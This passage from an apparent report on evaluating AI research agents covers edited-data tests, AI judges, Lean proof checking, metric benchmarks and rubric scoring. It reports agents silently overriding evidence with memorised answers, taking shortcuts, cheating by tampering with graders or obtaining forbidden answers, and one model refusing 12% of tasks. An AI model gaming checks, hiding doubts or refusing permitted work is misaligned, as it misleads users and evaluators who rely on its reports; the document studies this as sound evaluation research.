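Withdrawal is the less convincing of the two tests, because the agents had to choose an option. The Claude models still received 77% of the available credit after the evidence was removed. But an agent that says the data are missing and then selects the answer it remembers has arguably done nothing wrong. EGA allows for this if the agent reports that the data don't support an answer or are inconclusive, which happened in 35% of withdrawal runs. Only 16% claimed full support, so about half must have reported partial support. EGA counts those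 runs as failures to react unless the answer changed. The run at the start of this section was counted this way, even though the agent had said that the gene was missing.

### Should a scientist believe the edited data?

The reversal test avoids this problem, because the edited data support one of the options. The Claude models followed the new evidence in 61% of runs and kept the old answer in 30%. But a scientist might have good reason to keep the old answer. In one edit, Zhang and Li moved the activity of RHO, a gene known for its role in the eye's rod cells, into cone cells. Sonnet found that RHO was far more active in the cones, decided that the column "looks mis-annotated" and answered "from known biology". Its diagnosis was fairly accurate, since Zhang and Li had altered the column. Swapping two genes throughout a file also looks just like a labelling error.

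Zhang and Li reply that most runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict. They also point out that agents weren't much better at following reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of different cell types. Agents followed these in 67% of runs. When agents did question the data, they questioned only the evidence that contradicted the answer they expected.

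The reply is convincing for runs in which the agent overruled the data without comment. A scientist who distrusts a measurement should say so, and an agent that doesn't gives its user no chance to check. The reply is less convincing for runs like Sonnet's, where the agent spotted a real anomaly and got no credit for it under EGA. EGA is therefore a reasonable measure of whether answers depend on the data, but it somewhat understates how carefully the agents worked.

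Another difficulty is that some questions, read literally, have answers that editing the data can't change. The tendon question, for example, is about which marker "was used" to identify the cells, which depends on what the original researchers did.

Zhang and Li tested whether the agents were simply bad at the analysis by taking ten questions that named genes and replacing every gene name with a meaningless code, in both the data and the text. The Claude models' accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, while their accuracy with data fell only from 94% to 91%. The share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%, and EGA rose from 39% to 69%.

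This is strong evidence that the agents could do the analysis and that familiar gene names had kept them from acting on it. It doesn't show whether they had ignored the data or reasonably distrusted it, because an agent that can't recognise a gene also can't notice that the gene is behaving strangely. The agents also followed slightly more reversals on questions they could answer without data (62%) than on questions they couldn't (57%), which is the opposite of what we would expect if memory were the main obstacle.

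Hiding the names did less to stop the agents from answering by elimination. After withdrawal, they still received 52% of the credit, down from 79%. They checked the three remaining genes, found that none fitted, and chose the missing one.

Agents can also let prior knowledge override evidence when nobody has edited the data, and they may lose marks for it. In a review of GPT-5.5's work, *EpiBench* (2026) found seven tasks on which the agent computed the correct result but submitted something else. In four of them, the right answer was visible in the agent's own output before it switched to a more familiar default or a biological expectation. *TxBench-PP* (2026), a drug-research benchmark, describes a model that found the drug-gene pairing that the data best supported, then discarded it for one from the textbooks. Neither case involved suspicious data, so both support Zhang and Li's view that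 the problem is more than healthy scepticism.

### Graders that reward the wrong answer

Zhang and Li also used the edited datasets to test the graders. Suppose two agents receive the reversed tendon data. One follows the evidence and answers PAX7, while the other answers PECAM1. A good grader should give the first agent the higher score.

The flip AUC measures how well a grader separates runs that followed the reversed evidence from runs that did not. It is the probability that the grader gives a random run of the first kind a higher score than a random run of the second kind, with a tie counting as half. A perfect grader would get 1, a grader that scored at random would get 0.5, and one that always preferred the wrong run would get 0.

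BAISBench's own grader scored 0.11. Its score was bound to be low because it compares every answer with the original key and had no information about the edit. A run that follows the reversed evidence always scores zero, so at best it can tie with a run that chose some third option.

The results for AI judges are more informative, because a judge that reads the analysis could in principle recognise that the data support a different answer. Zhang and Li gave two models the question, the original key, a shortened trace and the agent's answer. Claude Opus 5.5 got a flip AUC of 0.12 and GPT-5.6 Sol got 0.10, no better than the simple grader. In one withdrawal run, Sonnet found that the gene in question was missing and called its answer "a low-confidence extrapolation", partly from prior knowledge. The Opus judge still gave the answer 6 out of 10. Zhang and Li did not have people check these scores,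 so they did not measure how far the judges agree with human experts.

### Partial repairs

Zhang and Li told the judges that matching the answer key was not enough, and that answers unsupported by the agent's own analysis must score low. This raised the flip AUC to 0.83 for the Opus judge and 0.73 for the GPT judge, but both still gave some credit to answers whose evidence had been withdrawn. A trace therefore contains useful evidence about whether an answer came from the agent's analysis, but can't establish it conclusively.

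The agents' own reports also helped show whether an answer came from the evidence. After a reversal, agents that followed the evidence said the data fully supported their answer in 84% of runs, compared with 13% for those that kept the old answer. These reports are easy to collect, but they might become less reliable if developers trained agents to score well on them.

Another fix was to add the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer". The Claude models never chose it when the data were intact, so it did not lower their accuracy. They chose it in 57% of withdrawal runs, which cut the credit for the old answer from 77% to 31%. This suggests many agents had picked the old answer because they had to pick something. The option made little difference with reversed data, where it would have been the wrong choice.

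Benchmark designers can also create new data, so that there is no published answer to remember. Li and Ho (2026) do this in *GeneBench-Pro*, a set of 129 problems in genetics and related fields. In one problem, the agent receives genetic screening results for a disease and records of potential partners. It has to estimate the risk that a couple's child will be affected when one parent has tested negative. A correct estimate has to account for carriers whom the test misses and include partners who were never tested.

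Because Li and Ho simulate the data, they know what causes what. They set the answer key to the value a correct analysis recovers from the files, and they run plausible but wrong analyses to check that these give clearly different answers. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) reports that reviewers estimated a typical problem would take a human expert 20 to 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28.7% of the problems in June 2026. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported 37.1% for the new model and 32.3% for Sol.

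Li and Ho found that agents often noticed signs of a problem in the data but did not change their analysis. Agents did something similar with the deleted genes in BAISBench, but there they could rely on what they already knew. In GeneBench-Pro, they usually get the answer wrong.

Simulated data bring a different problem, because the grader gives no partial credit. Zhang and Li edited four of the public GeneBench-Pro problems, including one on how a measure of DNA folding differs between patients and controls. The correct difference was 2.40, and Opus answered 1.87. When they swapped the two groups, the correct answer became −2.40 and Opus answered −1.87. Opus followed the change in the evidence but scored zero both times, the same as an agent that answered 1.87 both times.

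Zhang and Li therefore propose transform consistency, which checks whether an agent's answer changes in the way the edit requires, even if the original answer was wrong. Across the four problems, the Claude models' answers changed as required in 53% of runs. That is about as good as could be expected, since two runs on unchanged data agreed only 47% of the time. Imprecise analysis seems to be mostly what held the agents back on these problems. But transform consistency works only if the designers know exactly how an edit changes the answer, and they could make such an edit for only four of the ten public problems.

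### Shortcuts without a list of options

Agents can still find shortcuts when a test uses new data and open-ended answers. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to learn a mathematical relationship from training data. Instead, it derived the solution algebraically, with almost no error, and never read the data. The mathematics was correct, but the result didn't show whether the agent could learn from data.

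Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, tried to measure how often models reach correct answers in mathematics, physics and chemistry through shortcuts, which means guessing, searching or recalling a formula at the step the problem was meant to test. Among 11 models, the share of correct answers that involved a shortcut ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, an older model included as a weak reference. The other nine fell between 11% and 29%. Across all solutions, right or wrong, shortcuts appeared in 2.2% of those for textbook problems and 37.4% of those for Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark.

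What counts as a shortcut is partly a matter of judgement. Ren and colleagues accept ruling out listed options as a legitimate method, whereas Zhang and Li treat it as a failure to use the evidence. One of Ren and colleagues' main examples of a shortcut is also doubtful. A model had to find six consecutive primes with a given product, and did so by testing numbers near the product's sixth root. They call this a shortcut because it avoids the intended derivation, but a number has only one prime factorisation, so any six primes with the given product must be the right answer.

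The percentages come from a panel of AI judges, which agreed with human experts on about 75% of the solutions the experts had labelled. The panel missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts found and wrongly flagged 17% of the legitimate solutions. Ren and colleagues conclude that their percentages are lower bounds. This holds for the labelled set, where about a third of the solutions were shortcuts. Where shortcuts are rarer, false alarms could outnumber misses, so the lowest percentages may be too high.

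Their most useful experiment depends less on exact rates. They told three of the stronger models not to use shortcuts and let them decline problems they couldn't solve rigorously. Under the strictest instructions, reported accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined 22.5% of the problems. The share of answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. If the models had been able to derive the answers they had previously guessed, this share should have risen. The instructions did make the models decline some problems they could have solved, especially in physics, which may have hidden a small gain. Even so, most of the drop in accuracy appears to come from answers the models had reached without being able to derive them.

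## Open problems scored by a proof checker or a metric

An agent has to submit the derivation to a proof checker, so it can't pass by guessing a number or eliminating the other options. Proof checkers and performance metrics also work without an answer key, so evaluators can use them on problems that nobody has solved.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language in which people and AI models write mathematical statements and their proofs. It treats a statement as a type, roughly a description of a kind of object, and a proof as an object of that type. A proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that takes any proof of P and returns a proof of Q. A proof that something holds for every natural number can combine a proof for 0 with a function that turns a proof for n into a proof for n + 1. To check a proof, Lean works out the type of the submitted proof and compares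 it with the statement. If they match, the statement follows from Lean's axioms.

Few people write long proofs in this form. They mostly use tactics, short commands such as "argue by induction on n" or "simplify this equation", which Lean expands into the full object. A small program, the kernel, then checks that object. A faulty tactic may fail to find a proof, but the kernel will reject any invalid proof it produces. Evaluators still need to check for placeholders left where a step is missing and for axioms the author has added. Both are easy to spot because Lean can list all the axioms and placeholders that a proof depends on.

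When a proof fails, Lean reports where it broke and what is left to prove, so an agent can revise it and try again. Any proof Lean accepts is valid, even if the agent found it by luck, whereas extra tries on a multiple-choice test would let an agent gain marks by guessing.

Pass@k therefore matters more here than the average score. Suppose each attempt at a theorem has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working. The chance that at least one of 10,000 independent attempts works is above 99.99%, and Lean can identify the valid proofs automatically, so an agent that fails nearly every time is still useful. Without a reliable checker, a person would have to find about ten valid proofs among 10,000 plausible ones.

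### From exam answers to open problems

FrontierMath, which the research group Epoch AI runs, uses an answer key. Its problems are very hard, but an agent can get full marks by spotting a pattern without proving that it holds. The best score on Tier 4, the hardest level, was about 5% when Epoch launched it in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best systems.

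By then, agents were also solving problems that had no stored answer. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems is whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can, under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, they used roughly a century of agent time.

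OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, October 2026) dates the proof to October 18 and the Lean version to the next day. The result implies two other central conjectures in every dimension. One is the Kakeya conjecture, about how little space is needed to turn a needle, which human mathematicians had proved in three dimensions the year before.

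These results are much stronger evidence of mathematical ability than any exam score, because no published solution existed for the models to remember. But open problems make a poor conventional benchmark. Each can be used only once, since later models may learn the published proof. Nobody knows in advance how hard an unsolved problem is, so a failure is hard to interpret. And a list of solved problems doesn't give a success rate unless the company also publishes the ones its agents tried and failed to solve.

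### What a checked proof leaves to people

Lean can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches what mathematicians intended. For example, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers, because they include no negatives. The statement "(a − b) + b = a" is then false when a is 2 and b is 3, because the left side equals 3.

Mistakes that make a problem easier are more dangerous for scoring. Suppose the conjecture is that every object with property A also has property B, but a mistake in the formal version makes A impossible. The formal statement is then trivially true, because no object has property A, and a two-line proof will pass. An agent that makes thousands of attempts is fairly likely to find such a mistake. Someone who knows the field has to read the statement and all the definitions it uses, but not the proof, which may be far longer.

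Proving a correct formal statement may not settle the question people care about most. The official description of the Navier–Stokes problem, by the mathematician Charles Fefferman, allows an outside force in a proof of blowup, so OpenAI's theorem answers the problem as stated, but it left open whether a fluid can blow up without such a force. On November 20, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that it can, which Terence Tao described in a blog post that month. Both theorems pass a proof checker, but only people can explain why the second was still worth proving.

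A checked proof also doesn't show who had the idea. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Alpöge, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. The theorem is true either way, but anyone using it to measure what agents can do alone needs to know how much direction people gave them.

The only thing people still have to judge is whether a result matters. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* on September 11, 2026. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected to AI companies treating famous problems as a benchmark, because solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding.

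The proxy used to be good because someone who proved a famous conjecture nearly always understood the proof, could explain it and had often invented ideas that worked elsewhere. A search by thousands of agents may produce a valid proof without any of this. The volume of results adds to the difficulty. *复现论文，10 个模型集体“翻车”！PaperBenchX 找到了 AI 科研的卡点* (黄, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts at once on October 6, only some of them with Lean proofs. Lean could easily check 722 formal proofs, but people still need to read the papers to learn anything from them.

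The medallists' statement is compatible with using proof checking to measure the ability to prove theorems, but it counts against treating that ability as the whole of mathematical research. Research also includes choosing definitions, posing conjectures and finding out why something is true.

### Problems with a number to improve

Most scientific problems can't be stated as a theorem, but many come with a quantity that researchers want to raise or lower. In job-shop scheduling, a factory has to process many jobs on a set of machines and finish the last job as early as possible. A program can easily confirm that a schedule never uses a machine for two jobs at once and then read off the finishing time, so researchers can score a schedule without knowing the best possible one.

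*Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances* (2026) had agents write their own scheduling programs, and some of these programs beat the best published values. On one large instance, 15 of 16 autonomous runs with Claude models produced a valid schedule, and the shortest schedule took 527,000 time units. Rerunning an agent's solver with more computing power cut the length to 525,764. Schedule length can be used to rank schedules, but it usually doesn't show how far they are from the best possible one.

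To combine tasks with different units, evaluators need a common scale. A simple one gives 0 for the starting solution and 1 for an expert's:

score = (agent − start) / (expert − start)

Suppose the starting program classifies 60% of cases correctly, the expert's program 80% and the agent's 75%. The score is (0.75 − 0.60) / (0.80 − 0.60) = 0.75, so the agent has closed three quarters of the gap. Using error rates instead gives the same score, because (0.25 − 0.40) / (0.20 − 0.40) is also 0.75.

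Some benchmarks simply divide the agent's result by the expert's. This can give a very different impression:

| Agent's accuracy | Share of gap closed | Agent ÷ expert |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (nothing improved) | 0 | 0.75 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 80% | 1 | 1 |
| 84% | 1.2 | 1.05 |

A score of 0.75 can therefore mean that an agent did most of what the expert did, or that it did nothing at all.

The first formula has its own weakness when the expert barely improved on the starting result. If the starting result is 79%, the expert's is 80% and the agent's is 82%, the agent scores 3. If it scores 0 on two other tasks, its average is 1.0, which looks like expert performance on all three. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, avoids this by cutting off every score at 0 and 1.

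Its upper anchor is an estimate of what current technology can achieve, but the type of estimate varies by task. On six tasks it is a perfect answer, such as solving every chess puzzle. On others it is a calculated physical limit, a result slightly better than the best known design, or a target that the task's designers chose. A score of 100% can therefore mean perfection on one task and closely matching a reference solution on another.

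Capping scores at a human reference also hides differences between agents that pass it. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, rescored published runs of eight benchmarks. On ALE-Bench, which uses programming contests, the contest scores separated the ten best agents, but all ten tied when Hu scored only whether they had matched the median human. Nearly half the runs had beaten that human. Some apparent saturation therefore comes from the scoring rule, and evaluators can fix it without writing harder tasks.

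### From RE-Bench to REE

*RE-Bench* (2025) established much of this approach for AI research. It consists of seven machine learning engineering tasks built by the evaluation nonprofit METR. According to METR's *AI R&D Evaluation Report*, people and agents started from the same solution, had access to the same powerful graphics processors and could score their progress in the same way. Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. Of these, 82% scored above zero and 24% matched or beat the reference solution, whose score is set at 1. A typical expert therefore scored well below 1 in a working day.

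The result also depended on the time limit, and a claim that agents beat or trail experts on such tasks means little without it. With two hours per task, the best agents of the time scored four times as high as the experts, but with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the agents.

Later benchmarks took their tasks from published papers. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) used five papers that leading AI conferences had singled out in 2025. It kept each paper's data, evaluation code and older comparison methods but removed the paper's new method, so the agent had to come up with its own. To make sure the target was fair, Garikaparthi and colleagues put the missing method back and confirmed that it roughly reproduced the published scores.

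An agent that used GPT-5 beat the older methods in one of 15 runs. In that run, on a task about explaining predictions from time series, it also beat the paper's own method. Garikaparthi and colleagues describe this as a gap between capability and reliability. One success in 15 is compatible with a true success rate from about 0.2% to 32%, so the result shows little more than that success was possible and probably uncommon. Progress levelled off after about nine hours, and the agent often stuck with weak hypotheses or managed its time badly.

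*AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) gave agents less to start from. Each of the 20 tasks consists of a problem, a dataset and a metric, with no starting code. In one task, agents must write a program that rates how similar two sentences are, and they are scored by how well its ratings correlate with the reference ratings. Agents beat the best published human result on four tasks and fell short on 16. The models tested included GPT-4o and o3-mini, which were already old when the benchmark appeared in February 2026, so these results are weak evidence of how current agents would perform.

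By November 2026, results looked very different. *REE* (Xuan, 2026) presents 100 problems from active research in 23 fields. An agent starts with a working solution and has up to 12 hours to improve it. Claude Opus 5.5 beat an established expert solution on 86% of the problems, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so on 81%. Both passed the expert solutions within the first two hours on average.

EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) reports that hidden test cases decided the final scores. GLM-5.3 won on 67 of the 100 tasks and Grok 4.7 on 61. Opus won by more than five points on 72 tasks. Each model had only one run per task. With 100 tasks, the standard error of a win rate near 85% is about 3.5 percentage points, so Opus's lead over Sol is uncertain, but its lead over Grok is not.

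FrontierCS 2 deletes the key code from 48 computer science papers and gives agents five hours, without internet access, to write a better replacement. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* that Opus 5.5 succeeded on 58% of the tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 46%. In *Scientist World* (2026), agents beat a paper's reproduced method in 84% of attempts to improve on it and 74% of attempts to innovate. These results cover only ten environments, chosen because they require little computing. Runs that used more computing time or more turns scored hardly any better.

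Xuan found that the agents' best solutions mostly tailored or combined established methods. The comparison with established methods may also favour the agents, because an established method usually has to work on many datasets, whereas an agent with 12 hours can fit its solution closely to one problem and one score. RE-Bench's comparison between people and agents is fairer because its experts worked under the same conditions as the agents. Beating a field's standard method within hours is still useful to anyone who needs the better result, and much published research also adapts known methods to new problems.

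### What a metric settles in advance

Before an agent sees one of these tasks, someone has chosen the question and decided what counts as success and, in effect, when the work is finished. The task therefore meets Simon's first requirement for a well-structured problem, a definite test for any solution.

Automatic scoring leaves out much research, as the way designers choose tasks shows. Garikaparthi and colleagues started with 1,387 papers and used a language model and fixed rules to remove surveys, theoretical work, papers without public code or data, and projects that needed too much computing power. From the remaining 90, they chose five by hand, partly because a program could grade their results. Lupidi and colleagues took their tasks from public leaderboards, where researchers had already agreed on a dataset and a metric.

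*RSI-Forge* (2026) automates much of the preparation. One agent turns a paper into a task by writing the starting solution and the scoring program and measuring a target score. A second agent, which doesn't share the first one's working context, checks whether the scoring program measures what the research was about. Scripted tests then check that score differences are larger than the random variation between repeated evaluations. AI agents therefore do some of the work of deciding whether a metric fits a question, which is itself a research skill. But the process starts only from papers whose problems can be graded automatically, so people have already found a question and shown that progress on it is possible.

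Agents can also use the score to guide their work. In ResearchGym, they can run the grading program at any time to see whether an idea has helped and how far they are from the goal. A scientist without such a score has to decide whether a disappointing result means that the idea is wrong, the experiment was poor or the question needs changing. In one ResearchGym task, agents try to improve scores at extracting information from materials science texts. An agent that concluded, with good reason, that the metric rewards the wrong thing would get no credit for saying so.

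There is some evidence that agents do worse without this help. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions of unpublished papers, and the agents completed all the engineering but made no substantial progress on the questions. *Into the Unknown* (2026) poses open scientific problems, and none of its 135 submissions met every condition the graders set. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) has agents design their own experiments and metrics for 25 machine learning problems, and reports that all five models tested fell below the target. The designers of each test chose their own standard for success, so these failures can't be compared directly with the success rates on REE.

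### Accurate predictions without a mechanism

A cleaner comparison would score the same work both by a metric and by what people can learn from it. *EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for 26 problems in six sciences. In one, the agent gets puzzling observations of how Antarctic ice shelves flow. It can run experiments in a simulator for up to four hours, then must submit a written explanation, a program that makes predictions and a log of its experiments.

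The prediction program runs on new data and gets an ordinary numerical score. Two AI judges then answer yes-or-no questions, 306 in all, that scientists in the field helped to write. For the ice shelves, one question is whether the proposed mechanism explains why ice deforms differently when squeezed than when stretched. The judges can run their own experiments to see what follows from the mechanism. They also check whether the mechanism is consistent with the field's basic assumptions.

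| | Predictive accuracy | Insight questions | Problems failing basic checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 of 26 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 of 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 of 26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.9% | 36.2% | 15 of 26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.9% | 25.9% | 17 of 26 |

The best two agents predicted almost as well as the scientists' own models but supported far fewer insights. Their predictive scores were identical, but their scores on the insight questions differed by 13 percentage points, which a benchmark with only the predictive metric would have missed.

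Expert reviews of the logs suggest why. On a problem about how a worm searches for food, the agent adjusted the strength of connections between nerve cells until its model matched the target behaviour, then presented the result as the mechanism. Such a model can fit the data without explaining why the worm behaves as it does. On a fusion problem, Fable recognised that a result might be a numerical artefact but didn't run the simple test that would have settled it.

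The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Many insight questions come from what human scientists had already learned about these problems, which favours the human reference. An agent that discovered something true and unexpected would get no credit unless it answered a question on the list. However, the experts thought some of the judges' marks for agents were too generous. The fusion expert rated Fable's submission above the others reviewed, but considered it closer to a master's student's work than a researcher's.

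The judges also worked out some of the insights they credited to the agents. When they had to mark the submissions without using the simulator, Fable's insight score fell from 42.4% to 22.7%. Nearly half of its credit had therefore come from insights that a capable reader could extract from the mechanism but that Fable had not clearly derived.

Part of the gap may reflect the agents' goals. When Geng and colleagues told Fable, on two problems, that a good mechanism should be useful for future exploration as well as accurate, the insight questions contributed 10.0 and 7.9 percentage points more to its overall score. Giving it the questions added 32.5 and 15.8 points. The agent evidently did better when it was told what to look for. But two problems are too few for a firm estimate, and scientists facing a new phenomenon don't have the list of questions.

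### Overfitting and cheating

An agent that optimises a number can raise it without improving the work, even when acting in good faith. Suppose it tries 100 versions of a program that are all equally good, and random variation shifts each measured score by about one percentage point. The highest score will be around 2.5 points too high by luck. On a task where the expert improved on the starting score by 20 points, this error adds 0.125 to the normalised score.

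The standard remedy is to hide some test cases. The agent develops its solution on one set of data, and its final score comes from another set that it could not use to choose among solutions. *OWE-Bench* reports the difference between the two scores, which directly measures how much of an apparent improvement fails to carry over to the hidden data. *Scientist World* averages the visible and hidden results, so luck on the visible data can still raise an agent's score somewhat.

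Hiding data doesn't stop an agent from attacking the scoring process itself, for instance by interfering with the grader or obtaining answers it shouldn't have. Garikaparthi and colleagues therefore had a separate agent inspect the logs and file changes after each run, and tested this inspector on planted examples of cheating. A proof checker has an advantage here because its small kernel has one narrow job and many people have examined it, whereas a metric usually depends on scoring code written for a single task.

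Some agents cheat far more often than others. The security company Gray Swan measured cheating across 25 scenarios for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These rates depend on the scenarios, so evaluators can't simply subtract them from scores elsewhere. Grok's 61 wins on REE may all be genuine, but evaluators have reason to inspect the run before believing a surprisingly good score from a model with that record.

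### How much of AI research is improving a number?

Lupidi and colleagues view metrics more favourably. They argue that benchmarks have driven much of the rapid progress in machine learning and should do the same for research agents. They also point to the crisis in peer review as a sign that human judgement of research can be limited. On this view, an agent that improves a metric is doing the central work of the field, and requiring it to show deeper understanding holds it to a standard that much human research doesn't meet.

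This is a strong argument for some kinds of AI research. A company that wants a model to train faster or cost less to run can measure both, and it benefits from an improvement whether or not anyone can explain it. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) tests six such AI engineering tasks. Opus 5.5 matched or beat the human-built references on all six, with an overall index of 1.25, where 1 is the human level. The other ten agents averaged 0.60, and six of the 11 scored zero on making a model run efficiently. The Opus result is direct evidence about how soon AI could accelerate its own development, and in forecasts it should count for more than the lack of an elegant theory behind it.

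The argument is weaker for research in which the metric is only a proxy. An improvement found on a small model may disappear on a large one, and *Singularity-Bench* acknowledges that its tasks are smaller than real self-improvement would require. The problem is worse in safety research, where a model can score higher on an honesty test without becoming more honest. Someone has to notice when a metric no longer measures what it was meant to, and an agent rewarded only for raising the metric has no incentive to check.

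## Rubrics that break a published study into pass-or-fail items

A metric suits a project with one number to improve. But a machine learning paper may contain many experiments, and an agent reproducing the whole paper can get some right and others wrong. Evaluators usually score such a project with a rubric, which is a list or tree of conditions that the work must meet. They mark each condition separately and then combine the marks.

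*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), released by OpenAI in April 2025, uses pass-or-fail items to score agents' attempts to reproduce 20 papers that a leading machine learning conference had singled out in 2024. Unlike agents in CORE-Bench, which start with the original authors' code, agents in PaperBench get only the paper and some clarifications from its authors, and must write all the code themselves. They may use the web, but not the authors' code or anyone else's reproduction of the paper. A program searched the logs of 646 runs for forbidden web addresses, and the team gave ten runs a score of zero.

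### From a paper to a score

The top of each rubric states a broad aim, such as reproducing the paper's core contributions. The next level lists the contributions, and further levels divide them into smaller and smaller requirements. The items at the bottom, called leaves, are specific enough that an expert who knows the paper could check one in under 15 minutes. The rubrics for the 20 papers have 8,316 leaves in total, or about 416 per paper. One author of each paper helped write its rubric, which the agents never see.

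There are three types of leaf. One of the 20 papers is about predicting which examples a language model will forget as developers refine it, and its rubric includes all three:

- A code development item checks that the agent has written correct code for a step, such as generating a model's predictions on a test set.
- An execution item checks that the code ran, for instance that it evaluated a forecasting method on every listed model and dataset and recorded the scores.
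- A result match item checks for a finding, such as that removing one component of the forecasting method lowers its average score.

Result items alone could define success, since reproducing a paper means matching its results. Starace and colleagues added the other two types to give partial credit. Without them, an agent that wrote good code but made one mistake in running it would score the same as an agent that wrote nothing.

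Before grading, the evaluators copy the agent's files to a new virtual machine and run a script that the agent must supply. Only files that this rerun creates or changes can count as matching the paper's results, so a results table left over from the agent's own session earns no credit. A language model then marks each leaf of the rubric 1 or 0, because an expert would need tens of hours to grade one attempt. Starace and colleagues compared the model's marks with human ones in a separate test, JudgeEval.

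The score of each higher item is the weighted average of the items directly below it:

score = sum of (weight × score below) / sum of weights

The weights reflect how important an item is compared with its neighbours, not how difficult it is. As an invented example, suppose a paper claims that a new training method improves accuracy, and uses a second experiment to show which part of the method matters. A small rubric and one agent's marks might look like this:

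| Experiment | Item | Weight | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main (weight 3) | Code is correct | 1 | 1 |
| | Training ran to the end | 1 | 1 |
| | Accuracy improves as reported | 2 | 0 |
| Second (weight 1) | Code is correct | 1 | 1 |
| | Experiment ran to the end | 1 | 0 |
| | Result matches the paper | 2 | 0 |

main = (1 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 2 × 0) / 4 = 0.50

second = (1 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 2 × 0) / 4 = 0.25

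total = (3 × 0.50 + 1 × 0.25) / 4 = 0.44

The agent scores 44% without reproducing either result. In practice, OpenAI's o1 model similarly scored 43.4% on a cheaper version of PaperBench that marks only the code items, but 24.4% on the full benchmark with the same scaffold.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

In the main 2025 test, the best agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and averaged 21.0%. The agent with o1 averaged 13.2%, and four others scored below 10%. Most of the models often stopped early, reporting either that they had finished or that they had met a problem they couldn't solve. A second scaffold, which made agents use all their time, raised o1's score to 24.4% but lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to 16.1%.

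Starace and colleagues also recruited eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one. On three of the papers, they scored 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1. The model was ahead at first but improved little after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about a day. This comparison somewhat favours the people, because their figure uses the best of three attempts at each paper while o1's is an average over repeated runs. Their score suggests that even a skilled person shouldn't be expected to reach 100% in two days. The original authors' code would often fall short too, since much of it is incomplete or has bugs.

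These scores are now only of historical interest, but researchers still use the benchmark. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) uses it to test a new agent system. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) reuses its rubrics, but ran the reproduction test on only 15 of 23 papers because the other eight needed special infrastructure or too much computing power. A high score from a current model would be hard to interpret. Code for almost all the papers is online, and Starace and colleagues warned that future models might have learned it in training.

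*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a separate benchmark that the company UniPat AI released in October 2026, is a better guide to current agents. It extends the approach to 93 papers in fields such as antenna design, photonics, chemistry and robotics. Agents reproduce one key experiment from each paper, using the field's specialised software. The rubrics have 3,168 items in total, with a median of 38 per paper, and an item can earn partial credit. The grader scores every item only on what a fresh rerun produces, whereas PaperBench's code items can earn credit from the source code alone.

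Wu and colleagues report the average score and the number of tasks on which an agent scored above 90%, which they count as a full reproduction. They divide the items into modelling (choosing the right assumptions and parameters), execution (running the software properly) and validation (showing that the output supports the paper's claim).

| Agent | Average score | Tasks above 90% | Modelling | Execution | Validation |
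|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.1% | 13 of 93 | 72.7% | 69.4% | 52.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.2% | 12 of 93 | 71.0% | 69.9% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.1% | 9 of 93 | 69.9% | 71.2% | 45.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.5% | 7 of 93 | 67.0% | 67.2% | 47.8% |

Fable 5.1 refused 12% of the tasks, and its figures include Opus 5's work on those. GPT-6 Astra's lead over Fable is too small to mean much. The gap between average scores and full reproductions is much larger and appears for every agent. On 71 of the 93 tasks, none of the ten agents scored above 90%.

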